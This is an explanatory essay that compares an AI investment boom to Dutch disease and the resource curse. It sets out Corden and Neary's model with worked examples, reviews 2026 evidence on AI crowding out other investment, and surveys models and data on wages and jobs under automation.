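# Dutch disease as an analogy for AI economies that crowd out human labor

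## What is Dutch disease, and how does it differ from the resource curse?

Dutch disease is the decline of a country's other traded industries, usually manufacturing, when one sector booms. The classic trigger is a discovery of oil or gas. The booming sector draws in workers, some of the new income is spent on local services, wages rise, and factories that have to sell at world prices can no longer cover their costs. The resource curse is the wider and more disputed idea that countries rich in oil, gas or minerals tend to end up with slower growth, worse government or less democracy than countries without them.

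Writers on artificial intelligence borrow from both ideas, often under one name, and so conflate two claims that need separate tests, since either could be true while the other is false. The first claim, which comes from the economics of Dutch disease, is that an AI boom takes so much capital, electricity and labor that it leaves other industries short of all three. The second, known as the "intelligence curse", comes from the study of oil states. It is that governments and companies lose their reason to invest in people when they live on income from AI and no longer on people's work.

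### The gas field at Groningen

In 1959 drillers found gas near Slochteren, in the northeast of the Netherlands, in what proved to be Europe's largest gas field, Groningen. Production began in 1963 and peaked in 1976, and Dutch exports soared. The foreign money pushed up the value of the guilder, the Dutch currency, which made the country's other exports more expensive abroad. *The Economist* coined the term "Dutch disease" in its issue of 26 November 1977 to describe the damage to manufacturing, according to the survey *Resources Boom and Macroeconomic Adjustment*.

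The magazine retold the story in 2014, in a passage that Econlib, an economics website, reproduces. Unemployment had risen from 1.1% in 1970 to 5.1% in 1977, and corporate investment was falling sharply. The magazine blamed the strong guilder and the gas industry, which created few jobs. It also said that the Dutch had kept interest rates low to restrain the guilder, and that this sent investment abroad.

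It is hard to say how much of this the gas caused, and the Netherlands is not an especially good example of the disease named after it. The writer on Econlib points out that unemployment soared all over Western Europe in the 1970s, including in countries without a gas field like Groningen. *Manufacturing sector resiliency to energy booms* (1990), a Bank for International Settlements paper, lists two possible causes besides the gas boom, the jump in world energy prices and a government sector that grew on gas revenue. Dutch exports other than petroleum did suffer in the 1960s, but Gylfason (2006), in *The Dutch Disease*, judges that the problem "proved short-lived".

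### The model

The standard theory comes from Corden and Neary's *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982). Their economy has three sectors. Two are traded internationally: energy, which booms, and manufacturing, which later writers call the lagging sector. The third, services, stands for whatever people can only buy locally, such as haircuts, restaurant meals and building work. World markets set the prices of energy and manufactures, because the country is too small to affect them. The price of services adjusts until local supply meets local demand.

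In the simplest version of the model, labor is the only input that can move between sectors. Each sector has capital that the others can't use, and workers go where the pay is best until wages are the same everywhere. Everyone has a job, trade is balanced, and there is no money. The "real exchange rate" is the price of services relative to traded goods, and a rise in it is called a real appreciation. In an actual country, an appreciation can happen through a stronger currency or, where the government fixes the currency's value, through inflation at home.

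Corden and Neary model the boom as a one-time improvement in technology that lets the energy sector produce more with the same workers and capital. They concede that finding a mineral is not quite the same as a free technical advance, but argue that the difference matters little for working out who gains and which sectors shrink over the medium run. They also apply the analysis to booms that involve no minerals, such as the displacement of older industry by more advanced industry in Ireland, Japan and Switzerland. An AI sector that sells its output at world prices would also fit the model, in one respect more literally than a gas field does, because its boom would come from an actual improvement in technology.

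The boom then works through two channels. In the resource movement effect, better technology makes each energy worker worth more to an employer, so energy firms try to hire more of them, which raises the wage and draws workers out of both manufacturing and services. In the spending effect, people spend some of the new income on manufactures and some on services. Services can't be imported, so their price rises, service firms hire, and the wage goes up again. Factories that sell at the world price have to pay the higher wage without raising their prices, so they shed workers.

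Manufacturing shrinks under both the spending effect and the resource movement effect. Services may grow or shrink, because the spending effect draws workers in while the resource movement effect draws them out. In the model, real appreciation is a symptom of the economy adjusting to the boom, not a separate cause of manufacturing's decline, though people often blame it for that decline.

The mix of the two effects depends on the kind of boom. A booming sector that employs hardly anyone affects the rest of the economy almost entirely through spending, as Corden and Neary thought North Sea oil did in Britain. The spending effect is weaker if foreign investors own the new capital and take their profits home. If the government taxes away much of the gain, the spending effect depends largely on how it spends the money. If wages are stuck too high and some workers are already unemployed, the booming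 sector can hire them without taking anyone from a factory, and the resource movement effect disappears. That effect can reverse when the new technology saves so much labor that the booming sector needs fewer workers than before, a case directly relevant to AI.

Deindustrialization is also less certain once capital can move. Suppose manufacturing and services draw on one pool of capital, and manufacturing uses more capital per worker. When energy firms hire workers away, the two sectors have less labor for the same amount of capital, and manufacturing has to expand to absorb it. The resource movement effect therefore tends to expand manufacturing, while the spending effect still tends to shrink it. When capital can move among all three sectors, Corden and Neary find only a weak presumption that manufacturing shrinks. It is certain to shrink only if its ratio of capital to labor lies between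 those of energy and services.

### A windfall in numbers

A small example isolates the spending effect. A country has 100 workers. Manufacturing and services each produce 10 times the square root of the number of workers they employ, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. World markets set the price of manufactures at 1, and people spend half their income on manufactures and half on services. Because the two sectors produce in the same way and receive equal spending, each employs 50 workers and services also cost 1.

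Now the country starts to receive a windfall worth 46.7 units of manufactures in every period, from a gas field that employs nobody. Two conditions fix the new outcome:

- Wages must be equal in both sectors. The last worker hired adds 5 divided by the square root of the sector's workforce, so the price of services must equal the square root of service workers divided by manufacturing workers.
- Spending on services must equal spending on manufactures. The country buys all the manufactures it makes plus 46.7 of imports, so the value of service output must equal manufacturing output plus 46.7.

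Only one division of the workforce satisfies both.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in manufacturing | 50 | 36 |
| Workers in services | 50 | 64 |
| Output of manufactures | 70.7 | 60 |
| Output of services | 70.7 | 80 |
| Price of services | 1 | 1.33 |
| Wage, in manufactures | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Wage, in services | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Manufacturing loses 14 of its 50 jobs even though its technology, customers and prices have not changed. People's consumption of manufactured goods still rises, from 70.7 to 106.7, because the windfall pays for imports.

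An hour's pay buys more manufactures than it did but fewer services, so the effect on workers depends on what they buy. A worker who splits spending evenly between the two gains about 2%, and one who spends more than about 57% of the wage on services is worse off. The country's real income, measured with the same price index, rises by about 31%. Most of that goes to whoever receives the windfall and to the owners of service firms, and the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls from 50% to 39%. Corden and Neary also show, in general terms, that the spending effect can raise or lower the real wage, while the resource movement effect, absent here, raises it.

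### When the shift does harm

So far nothing has gone wrong. The country can buy more of everything, and because it can't import haircuts or houses, it spends some of its gas money on them at home, which moves workers from factories to services. *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary* discusses at length an essay that Neary wrote alone in 1982. He argued there that the decline of industry needs treatment only when a country wants a large manufacturing sector for non-economic reasons, or when something such as sticky wages stops workers from moving smoothly. The word "disease" came from *The Economist*, and Corden and Neary never really endorsed it.

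The main argument for keeping the word "disease" is based on learning by doing. Van Wijnbergen (1984), in *The 'Dutch disease'*, observes that technology tends to advance faster in traded industries than in those sheltered from foreign competition, and hypothesizes that it advances through accumulated experience rather than simply with time. Each firm contributes too little to this shared experience to consider its contribution when deciding how many people to employ. A windfall that moves workers out of manufacturing then reduces the country's future productivity, and prices and wages don't reflect the loss.

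How large that cost is depends on who does the learning. Torvik (2001), in *Learning by doing and the Dutch disease*, uses an economy much like the one above, with a windfall that employs nobody and labor moving between two sectors. His rule for productivity growth in traded industry comes to

growth = *v* × (share of workers in traded industry) + *d* × *u* × (share of workers in services)

where *v* and *u* measure how much each sector learns from its own work, and *d* is the fraction of the services' learning that spills over to industry. Earlier models set *u* to zero. Put *v* at 4% a year, purely for illustration, and the example's manufacturing productivity grows by 2% a year before the windfall and by about 1.4% after it, for as long as the windfall keeps the workers in services. But if services learn as fast as factories do and all of it spills over, growth doesn't change at all. Torvik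 shows that in the long run output and productivity may rise or fall in either sector, and doubts that "only the traded sector learns" is equally true of Norway, Nigeria and Zimbabwe.

The booming sector can learn too. In *Dutch Disease Dynamics Reconsidered*, Bjørnland, Thorsrud and Torvik (2019) model an economy in which what the oil industry's suppliers learn spills over to other industries. They had Norway in mind, where shipbuilding engineers worked out how to drill in deep, rough water and later exported that knowledge. Since 1970, the share of workers in traded industries has fallen considerably faster in Norway than in Sweden, which imports its oil, as the theory of Dutch disease predicts. Yet labor productivity has grown faster in Norway, even excluding the oil sector.

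A comparison of two countries is weak evidence on its own, so Bjørnland and colleagues also used Norwegian data to separate the effects of growth in oil activity from those of higher oil prices. When activity in the oil sector expanded, value added per worker rose in nearly every industry, including manufacturing. When only the oil price rose, they found no such spillover. This suggests that the productivity gains came from the difficult technical work the boom required, rather than from the extra income. Norway also had unusual policies. It insisted on national participation in its oil industry early on, and its petroleum fund limits how much oil income the country spends at once. A country that relies on foreign companies for drilling expertise may get mostly the spending effect.

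The shift can also do harm when the boom ends. Ebrahimzadeh (2017), in *Dutch Disease*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, argues that the right policy depends on whether the new income is permanent. If it is, a smaller manufacturing sector may simply be part of being a richer country, and the government's job is to retrain workers and keep exports varied. If the income is temporary, the country will need its old industries again, but they may not recover because the workers have moved on and taken their know-how with them. Governments can also find it hard to cut spending they took on during the boom. The Dutch state spent part of its gas money on a very generous welfare system, Ebrahimzadeh writes, and found it politically impossible to reverse when the income dropped.

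Saving is the usual remedy. In the worked example, if the government put the whole 46.7 into a fund abroad, there would be no spending effect and manufacturing would keep its 50 workers, but people would not consume any more until the fund paid out.

### The resource curse and the rentier state

In the model, a country with Dutch disease is richer than it was, whereas a country with the resource curse is supposed to be worse off, and not only economically. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2018) defines the curse as the harmful effects of natural-resource wealth on a country's economic, social or political well-being. The apparent symptoms include less accountable government, more corruption, a more volatile economy and a higher risk of civil war. Richard Auty introduced the term "resource curse" in 1993, sixteen years after *The Economist* coined "Dutch disease". In *Dutch Disease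 and the Resource Curse*, Menon and van der Meulen Rodgers (2026) observe that Dutch disease now often counts as one of the mechanisms behind the curse, though they also think the curse is less widespread than economists used to believe.

It is one mechanism among several. Frankel (2012), in *The Natural Resource Curse*, sorts the proposals into six:

- a long-run fall in commodity prices, which he rejects because prices don't appear to trend downward
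- volatile prices
- the permanent crowding out of manufacturing
- autocratic or oligarchic institutions
- anarchic institutions
- a cyclical form of Dutch disease, which comes and goes with the boom

Two of the six fall under the economics already described. The two about institutions need a different theory, which starts with what economists call rent: income from controlling something scarce, beyond what is needed to bring it into use. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to find, pump and ship, including ordinary profit, and sells for $70, then $50 is rent.

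A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its people's work. Scholars of the Middle East took up the idea in the 1970s to explain the region's oil governments. A later, stricter definition adds that the rents come from abroad, that they go straight to the state, and that only a few people take part in producing them. Such a government can pay its bills whether or not its citizens are educated, healthy or employed.

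Corden and Neary's model of Dutch disease has no government, and the workers who leave the factories all find jobs elsewhere, sometimes at better pay. Dutch disease therefore doesn't support the claim that AI income would weaken the incentive to invest in people, even if an AI boom badly hurts other industries. That claim depends on AI yielding large rents and on those rents reaching governments or owners who can do without most people's work.

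## Is the AI boom already crowding out other industries?

Data centers take builders, and probably savings, that other industries would have used. But the effects economists have measured so far are small compared with the sums going into AI, and the dollar hasn't risen as the guilder did. This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one several economists were making by late 2026, when they warned that AI was giving the United States Dutch disease, or something like it.

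Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said in October that AI was giving the US economy Dutch disease. In Apollo's *AI’s Insensitivity to Interest Rates Is a Problem for the Fed*, he argues that AI is draining capital, power and labor from vulnerable sectors such as housing and autos. High interest rates hurt both industries because their customers usually borrow, but they barely affect AI because the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest data centers, keep spending. Slok warned that this makes it harder for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to cool the economy, according to Stocktwits' *AI Boom Is Triggering ‘Dutch Disease’ In The US Economy*.

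Ignazio Angeloni, a former member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, reached a similar diagnosis in November but blamed long-term interest rates rather than a strong currency. The dollar has fallen over the past two years, so a strong currency can't be what is hurting American industry. In *How the AI Boom Could Trigger a New Dutch Disease*, Angeloni (2026) argues that technology companies have borrowed so much that they have pushed up long-term rates, which discourages investment everywhere else. He points to data from the consultancy Oxford Economics, in which US investment is robust in information technology and flat or falling in other sectors.

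Harm to housing would be a surprising result of Dutch disease, because housing belongs with services in Corden and Neary's terms, and the spending effect should help it. Car making fits the lagging sector well because it is a traded industry. If AI is hurting both, either the resource movement effect is outweighing the spending effect or something outside the model is contributing.

### Who pays for the chips?

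The boom is big enough to affect other industries. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) estimates that it will take investment averaging 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country put into its railroads, highways or telecommunications networks during their booms. Five companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which for the first time is more than the companies' combined operating cash flow, so they now have to borrow from the same lenders as everyone else.

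Much of this money goes abroad. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, told the trade publication Construction Owners that about two-thirds of data center investment pays for imported chips and computing equipment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes three-quarters and suspects the true share is higher. This is one reason the textbook currency effect is missing. Gas exports brought foreign money into the Netherlands, whereas building American data centers has so far mostly sent money abroad. A country that exports the chips would be closer to the Dutch case.

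An investment boom can still raise a currency if foreigners finance it. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, finds that investment outside technology rose during the tech boom of the 1990s, mainly because so much foreign capital flowed into the United States. He sees no such inflow in the current data. Furman's trade figures are consistent with that. The deficit in AI equipment has surged, and a Federal Reserve study reported by Fortune in April 2026 found that AI had added $200 billion to the trade deficit. But the overall trade balance has hardly moved, because the rest of the deficit has shrunk.

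The most common argument against crowding out is that imported equipment uses few American workers or factories. That's true, but someone still has to finance the equipment. A country's investment must equal its own saving plus what it borrows from abroad, and that borrowing roughly equals its trade deficit. If the total trade deficit hasn't grown, the money for AI has to come from higher saving at home or lower investment in other things, and higher interest rates encourage both.

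Corden and Neary's model assumes balanced trade and no borrowing, so it has no interest rate channel. The closest parallel in the model is the resource movement effect, with savings in place of labor.

### Borrowing costs

Krugman's *Who Dropped the Bonds?* (2026) makes the strongest case that this channel is already large. His argument depends on the economy being near full employment. In a slump, extra spending puts idle money and people to work and may even encourage other firms to invest. When unemployment is low and inflation is high, as in 2026, borrowers have to outbid one another for funds. He reports that the rate on a standard 30-year mortgage rose from about 6% just before the Iran war to almost 7.3% at the start of October, which adds $431 a month to the payments on a $500,000 loan. He thinks AI's demand for funds is probably the biggest cause, though he believes the war triggered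 the rise and indebted investors made it worse by cutting their debts.

Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle had reached a very different conclusion in August. They put AI investment at about $600 billion for 2026 and estimated that the resulting surge in debt had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. That increase might reduce investment outside AI by $10 billion, or less than two cents for every dollar of AI investment.

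The two views partly cover different months. Long-term rates rose especially fast in September, after Goldman had published. Corporate loans and mortgages differ, but if AI caused even a tenth of the rise in mortgage rates, that would be more than twice Goldman's figure. AI's actual share of the rise is much harder to estimate. Krugman finds little sign that fears of inflation or of a government default drove rates up. Angeloni thinks the Trump administration's unpredictable policies contributed a great deal, which weakens Angeloni's own diagnosis, since it relies on interest rates as the mechanism.

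Slok observes that AI companies ignore high interest rates. Krugman's explanation is that chips lose value quickly, so interest is a small part of their cost. Suppose a chip loses 25% of its value each year and a building loses 2%. The yearly cost of owning either is that loss plus interest. If the interest rate rises from 6% to 7.3%, the chip's yearly cost rises from 31% to 32.3% of its price, an increase of about 4%. The building's rises from 8% to 9.3%, an increase of about 16%. The same rate increase therefore discourages investment in houses and factories about four times as much as investment in chips.

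Investment outside AI has been weak. Furman calculates that private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. At the current size of the economy, that drop is roughly $235 billion a year, more than twenty times what Goldman attributes to borrowing costs. Krugman sees a similar divergence between technology and all other investment since the start of 2023 as plain evidence of crowding out. But opposite trends can't show that one caused the other, and the construction industry gives good reasons for caution.

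### Builders and factories

US spending on data center construction overtook spending on offices at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Overtake Offices in US Construction-Spending Shift* (2026). In May 2026, spending on data center construction was 23% higher than a year earlier, and spending on factory construction was 22% lower, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). Furman finds the same 22% drop for factories over the year to autumn, after adjusting for construction costs, and drops of 13% for both offices and warehouses.

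Some of this is Corden and Neary's resource movement effect. Goldman's economists found that gross margins on data centers are more than twice those on non-tech construction projects, so builders move crews and equipment to data centers. Axios gives no estimate of how many other projects this has displaced.

If builders were only moving from one kind of project to another, total construction would stay about level. But in its report for July, KPMG (2026) describes total activity as shrinking after adjusting for inflation, while costs rise. Something else must also be reducing the demand for buildings or making them harder to supply.

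The most likely cause of the fall in factory construction is the end of an earlier boom. Subsidies under President Biden, including the CHIPS Act's subsidies for semiconductor plants, drove factory construction to a record around the end of 2024. Tara Sinclair, an economist who worked on the subject at the Treasury under Biden, told PolitiFact that spending was still well above its pre-2021 level but that the boom seemed to be over. Anirban Basu, a construction industry economist, also blamed trade policy, according to Construction Owners. These explanations fit the timing better than interest rates do, because factory construction had already fallen 22% by May, months before rates jumped in September.

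Tariffs make it especially hard to isolate AI's effect, because the government applied them unevenly. A Washington Post analysis of American manufacturing's slump, carried by The Spokesman-Review in October 2025, reported that imports of servers, high-end chips and power systems had risen 64% that year. The government had exempted much of this hardware from the new tariffs but gave other manufacturers no such general relief. Krugman adds that changes in the tax code effectively subsidize data centers. Both policies favor AI, so their effects will look like Dutch disease when AI is compared with other industries.

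### Skilled workers

Data centers' demand for electricians and other building workers is heavily concentrated in certain areas. A local official estimated in Fortune (2026) that data centers take up at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio. The share is at least half for the electricians' union local in the Washington, D.C., area. In places like these, anyone who wants to wire a school or a factory is probably competing with data centers for workers.

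But the number of workers isn't fixed. The national federation of building trades unions had a record number of members and apprentices in 2025, and its president credited data centers and power plants as well as the Biden-era subsidies. The more of these apprentices who would otherwise have been out of work, the weaker the resource movement effect.

Nationally, data center construction also adds less to demand for workers than the size of the investment suggests. A data center campus that draws 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, and roughly two-thirds of that buys computing equipment. A contractors' association estimates that each extra $1 billion of construction spending creates demand for 3,450 jobs, Fortune (2026) reported in February. Even if the remaining third all went to construction, the campus would need about 9,400 workers. The association also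 forecast that the industry would need fewer new workers in 2026 than it had forecast for previous years.

### Electricity and equipment

Fortune reported that data centers accounted for half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025. If the projects in Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast go ahead, they will use at least as much power as all American homes do now. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that energy bottlenecks could keep inflation high and overheat some regions while other sectors stay weak. That would be another version of the resource movement effect, with electricity as the scarce input. But neither the demand figures nor the IMF's warning shows how much output other industries have already lost to expensive power.

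Orders for transformers and switchgear exceeded what factories could make, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and then 50% tariffs on steel, aluminum and copper wire raised the equipment's price further. Shortages also slow the data centers themselves. KPMG reports longer waits for grid connections, and says that three-quarters of voters don't want a data center in their community.

Data centers compete for components as well as power. Krugman points to soaring prices for memory chips, which hurt makers of cars and personal computers. This effect doesn't depend on the dollar or American interest rates, so it can reach manufacturers in countries with few data centers.

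Shortages benefit the companies that make the scarce goods. Kapadia (2026) reports in *Data center construction boom driving historic manufacturing opportunities* that manufacturers, from multinationals such as Siemens and ABB to small family firms, are investing to supply data centers. Corden and Neary's model omits this gain because its manufacturing sector sells nothing to the booming sector. Suppliers to oil companies in Norway gained in a similar way, and they passed on what they had learned. It is unknown whether American suppliers will teach other industries anything, and Kapadia asks how long the orders will last.

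### Furman's simulation

Adding up the channels one at a time risks counting some effects twice and missing others. Furman instead used FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. He compared an economy with that extra spending to one without it. In the simulation, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when output or inflation runs high, and higher rates hold back housing and other investment. Another version adds the rise in the stock market that came with the boom.

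| Simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Buildout plus stock market gains, so far | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Buildout alone, levelling off at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Buildout alone, growing by a further 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

The buildout adds little to GDP because, of the extra 1.3%, about 1 percentage point is imported equipment. The small fall in unemployment means some of the extra workers had been jobless rather than employed in other industries. Furman stresses that this is only one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI. It also measures total output, which can rise while particular industries shrink, so a small effect on GDP doesn't rule out Dutch disease.

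The stock market half of the result is the closest thing in these figures to the spending effect. People whose shares have gone up spend more, partly on local services. Angeloni doubts that this matters much, because so few people hold the gains or work in the technology sector. In Furman's simulation, however, the stock market gains add as much to GDP as the whole buildout does. Much of this spending rests on what investors expect AI to earn, whereas Dutch gas money came from fuel that customers had already paid for. If the buildout stopped and the stock market gains vanished, growth in Furman's simulation would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

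## What happens to workers if the booming sector can do their jobs?

A gas boom draws workers out of factories but can't replace them there, so labor stays scarce. Even a boom that saves labor only releases the booming industry's own workers to other sectors. AI that can do people's jobs, by contrast, adds to the supply of labor in every sector. This is the most serious flaw in the analogy, because Dutch disease theory explains how workers move between sectors and assumes there will be demand for their labor.

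### A hundred AI workers

Adding 100 AI workers to the 100-worker economy of the first section, without its windfall, raises the number of workers in each sector from 50 to 100. Each AI worker is exactly as productive as a person, and none of them belong to the human workers. Since each extra worker adds less than the one before, the last one hired now adds only 0.50, and no employer will pay a person more than that.

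If the other inputs, such as machines, buildings and land, then double in both sectors, each worker, human or AI, has as much to work with as each person had at the start.

| | No AI | 100 AI workers | 100 AI workers, other inputs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 141 | 200 | 283 |
| Wage | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Income of human workers | 71 | 50 | 71 |
| Income of AI owners | 0 | 50 | 71 |
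| Income of owners of other inputs | 71 | 100 | 141 |
| Human labor share | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The wage recovers but the labor share doesn't, so AI could make human workers a small part of the economy without making them poor. The wage depends on how much equipment and land there is per worker, human or AI, while the labor share depends on how many AI workers there are per person. With nine AI workers for every person, and other inputs to match, the wage would still be 0.71 but the labor share would be 5%.

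None of this looks like Dutch disease. Neither sector shrinks, and services still cost 1, so there is no real appreciation.

### Wages and the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies the same logic to an extreme case in which AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, or compute, and the supply of compute grows without end. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can keep growing only if bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, expands too. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Growth doesn't require more supplementary work, and his possible examples of this kind include hospitality, crafts and the work of academic economists.

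In the long run AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Any kind that only people did would stay fixed while everything else grew, holding back the whole economy. People can still do bottleneck work alongside AI, but their pay then depends on how much compute they save. If the compute that replaces an hour of an accountant's work rents for $30, no employer will pay the accountant more than $30 for that hour. The same ceiling applies to supplementary work that AI never takes over, because if pay rose above it, somebody would automate the job.

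In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's formula is

output = *A* × (compute + compute needed to replace all human workers)

where *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. The labor share is the second term in the brackets divided by the sum of both. As compute grows, that share tends to zero and wages level off.

The limit may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for a human brain and a 2023 estimate of 10²¹ for all the world's computers. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, those computers could have replaced at most 100,000 people. AI may need far less computing for many jobs, and the world has built many more chips since 2023.

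Restrepo also proves that workers as a group don't end up earning less than they did before AI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as before and earn their old wages. This proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. That condition fails in the case shown in the middle column of the table, because workers who wanted to set up such a zone would also need machines and land, and would have to outbid employers of AI for them.

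Wages can keep growing if AI also does research. In Restrepo's equations, they then rise with technology, though more slowly than output. Suppose compute grows by 10% a year, but technology grows by only 5% because new ideas get harder to find. Wages then grow by 5% a year and output by 15%, so labor's share of income still tends to zero.

### Before full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task people can. In the model, machines take over tasks in order of how much compute they require, starting with those that need the least. Automation raises wages at first, because cheaper machine work makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. Investment in more machines pushes wages up again,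 so the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

Labor stays scarce as long as the automated share of tasks is below capital divided by the sum of capital and labor, with both measured in units that do the same amount of work. With ten times as much capital as labor, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of that case, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that further automation will benefit workers.

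They simulate four scenarios:

- In business as usual, machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output and wages rise forever, at about the pace of the past century.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Output grows much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, the same happens within five years.
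- In a bout of automation, AI takes over many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up.

These collapses are compatible with Restrepo's proof. In his model, people work without machines before AI arrives, so the proof guarantees only that total wages won't fall below what labor can earn by itself. Wages under full automation in Korinek and Suh's model are at exactly that level. Workers lose the premium they earned because production with machines required labor. Today's wages already include much of that premium, so total wages could fall below today's level without contradicting the proof.

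In Korinek and Suh's model, fixed resources such as minerals make the outlook worse and can cause stagnation as well as a collapse in wages. But wages can keep growing if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as judge or priest, even when machines could do them.

### Comparative advantage

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Suppose a gigaflop, a small unit of computing power, can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same gigaflop can produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. It is then more valuable to use the gigaflop for engineering and have the human doctor see the patient, even though AI would produce five times as much value treating patients.

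Restrepo's ceiling on the human doctor's pay depends on the price of compute. Because AI is five times as good, an hour of the doctor's work can't earn more than a fifth of what the gigaflop rents for. At a rent of $2,000, the ceiling is $400, so the doctor can still earn $200. If the rent fell to $50, the ceiling would be $10. Comparative advantage guarantees that the doctor has something useful to do, but it doesn't determine the pay.

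Smith replies that compute won't become cheap in this sense, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for it. Restrepo's basic model partly supports this claim, because the price of compute stays above zero however much there is. But in the model that price settles at a constant instead of rising with output, so wages stop rising too.

Smith's argument also requires a limit that applies to AI and not to people. Compute is such a limit, but energy and land aren't, because people need them too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, yet they lost the competition for city land and people's time. If AI companies could turn any amount of energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith therefore wants laws to keep data centers from taking too much energy and land, though he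 thinks the difficulty of making chips may limit them enough by itself.

### Work that people want people to do

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas is hopeful about demand for human labor. He argues that as people get richer, they spend more on things whose value depends on a person providing them, from teaching and nursing to live performance. In one experiment he describes, people bid for art prints, and a print's value rose by 44% for being the only copy if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. The American industries he has in mind, including education, care and hospitality, already employ nearly 50 million people.

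This is the spending effect again, with AI in place of gas. Suppose the 100-worker economy gets 400 AI workers and no extra machines or land. If AI can work in both sectors, the wage falls to 0.32 and the labor share to 10%. If customers insist on people for all services, the price of services doubles and everyone leaves the factories for service jobs, as in an extreme case of Dutch disease. The wage is 1, measured in manufactures, which gives a worker who splits spending evenly the same standard of living as before AI. The labor share is 25%, and adding more AI workers doesn't lower it further. Workers are much better off than if AI could work in both sectors.

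The result depends on people continuing to spend half their income on human services. If they spent only a tenth, half the workforce would have to compete with AI in the factories, and the labor share would return to 10%. The economist Philip Trammell raises this problem in a comment on Imas's essay. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is close to zero. Trammell attributes this to inventors creating other things to buy, and says AI would speed that up. Imas concedes that the labor share may fall, but expects it to remain substantial.

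### Hiring and pay so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and measured employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

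Employment grew by about 6% across all occupations and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI, so AI hasn't caused widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

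The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The declines are largest where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Base pay has hardly moved. In the models, everyone still has a job and the whole loss is in lower wages, so the payroll data don't yet test the models' predictions about pay.

It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points, and adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Education may be the real explanation, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because AI does best at what people learn from books. Brynjolfsson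 and colleagues add that the groups were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys.

Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist who diagnosed Dutch disease in October, had argued in June that young people were struggling because employers were neither hiring nor firing much. Google economists blamed interest rates. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked in the earlier round of increases, and it remains after adjusting only for occupations' exposure to interest rates.

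Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25, either in absolute terms or relative to older graduates and to young people without degrees. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with the four summers before it. The unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

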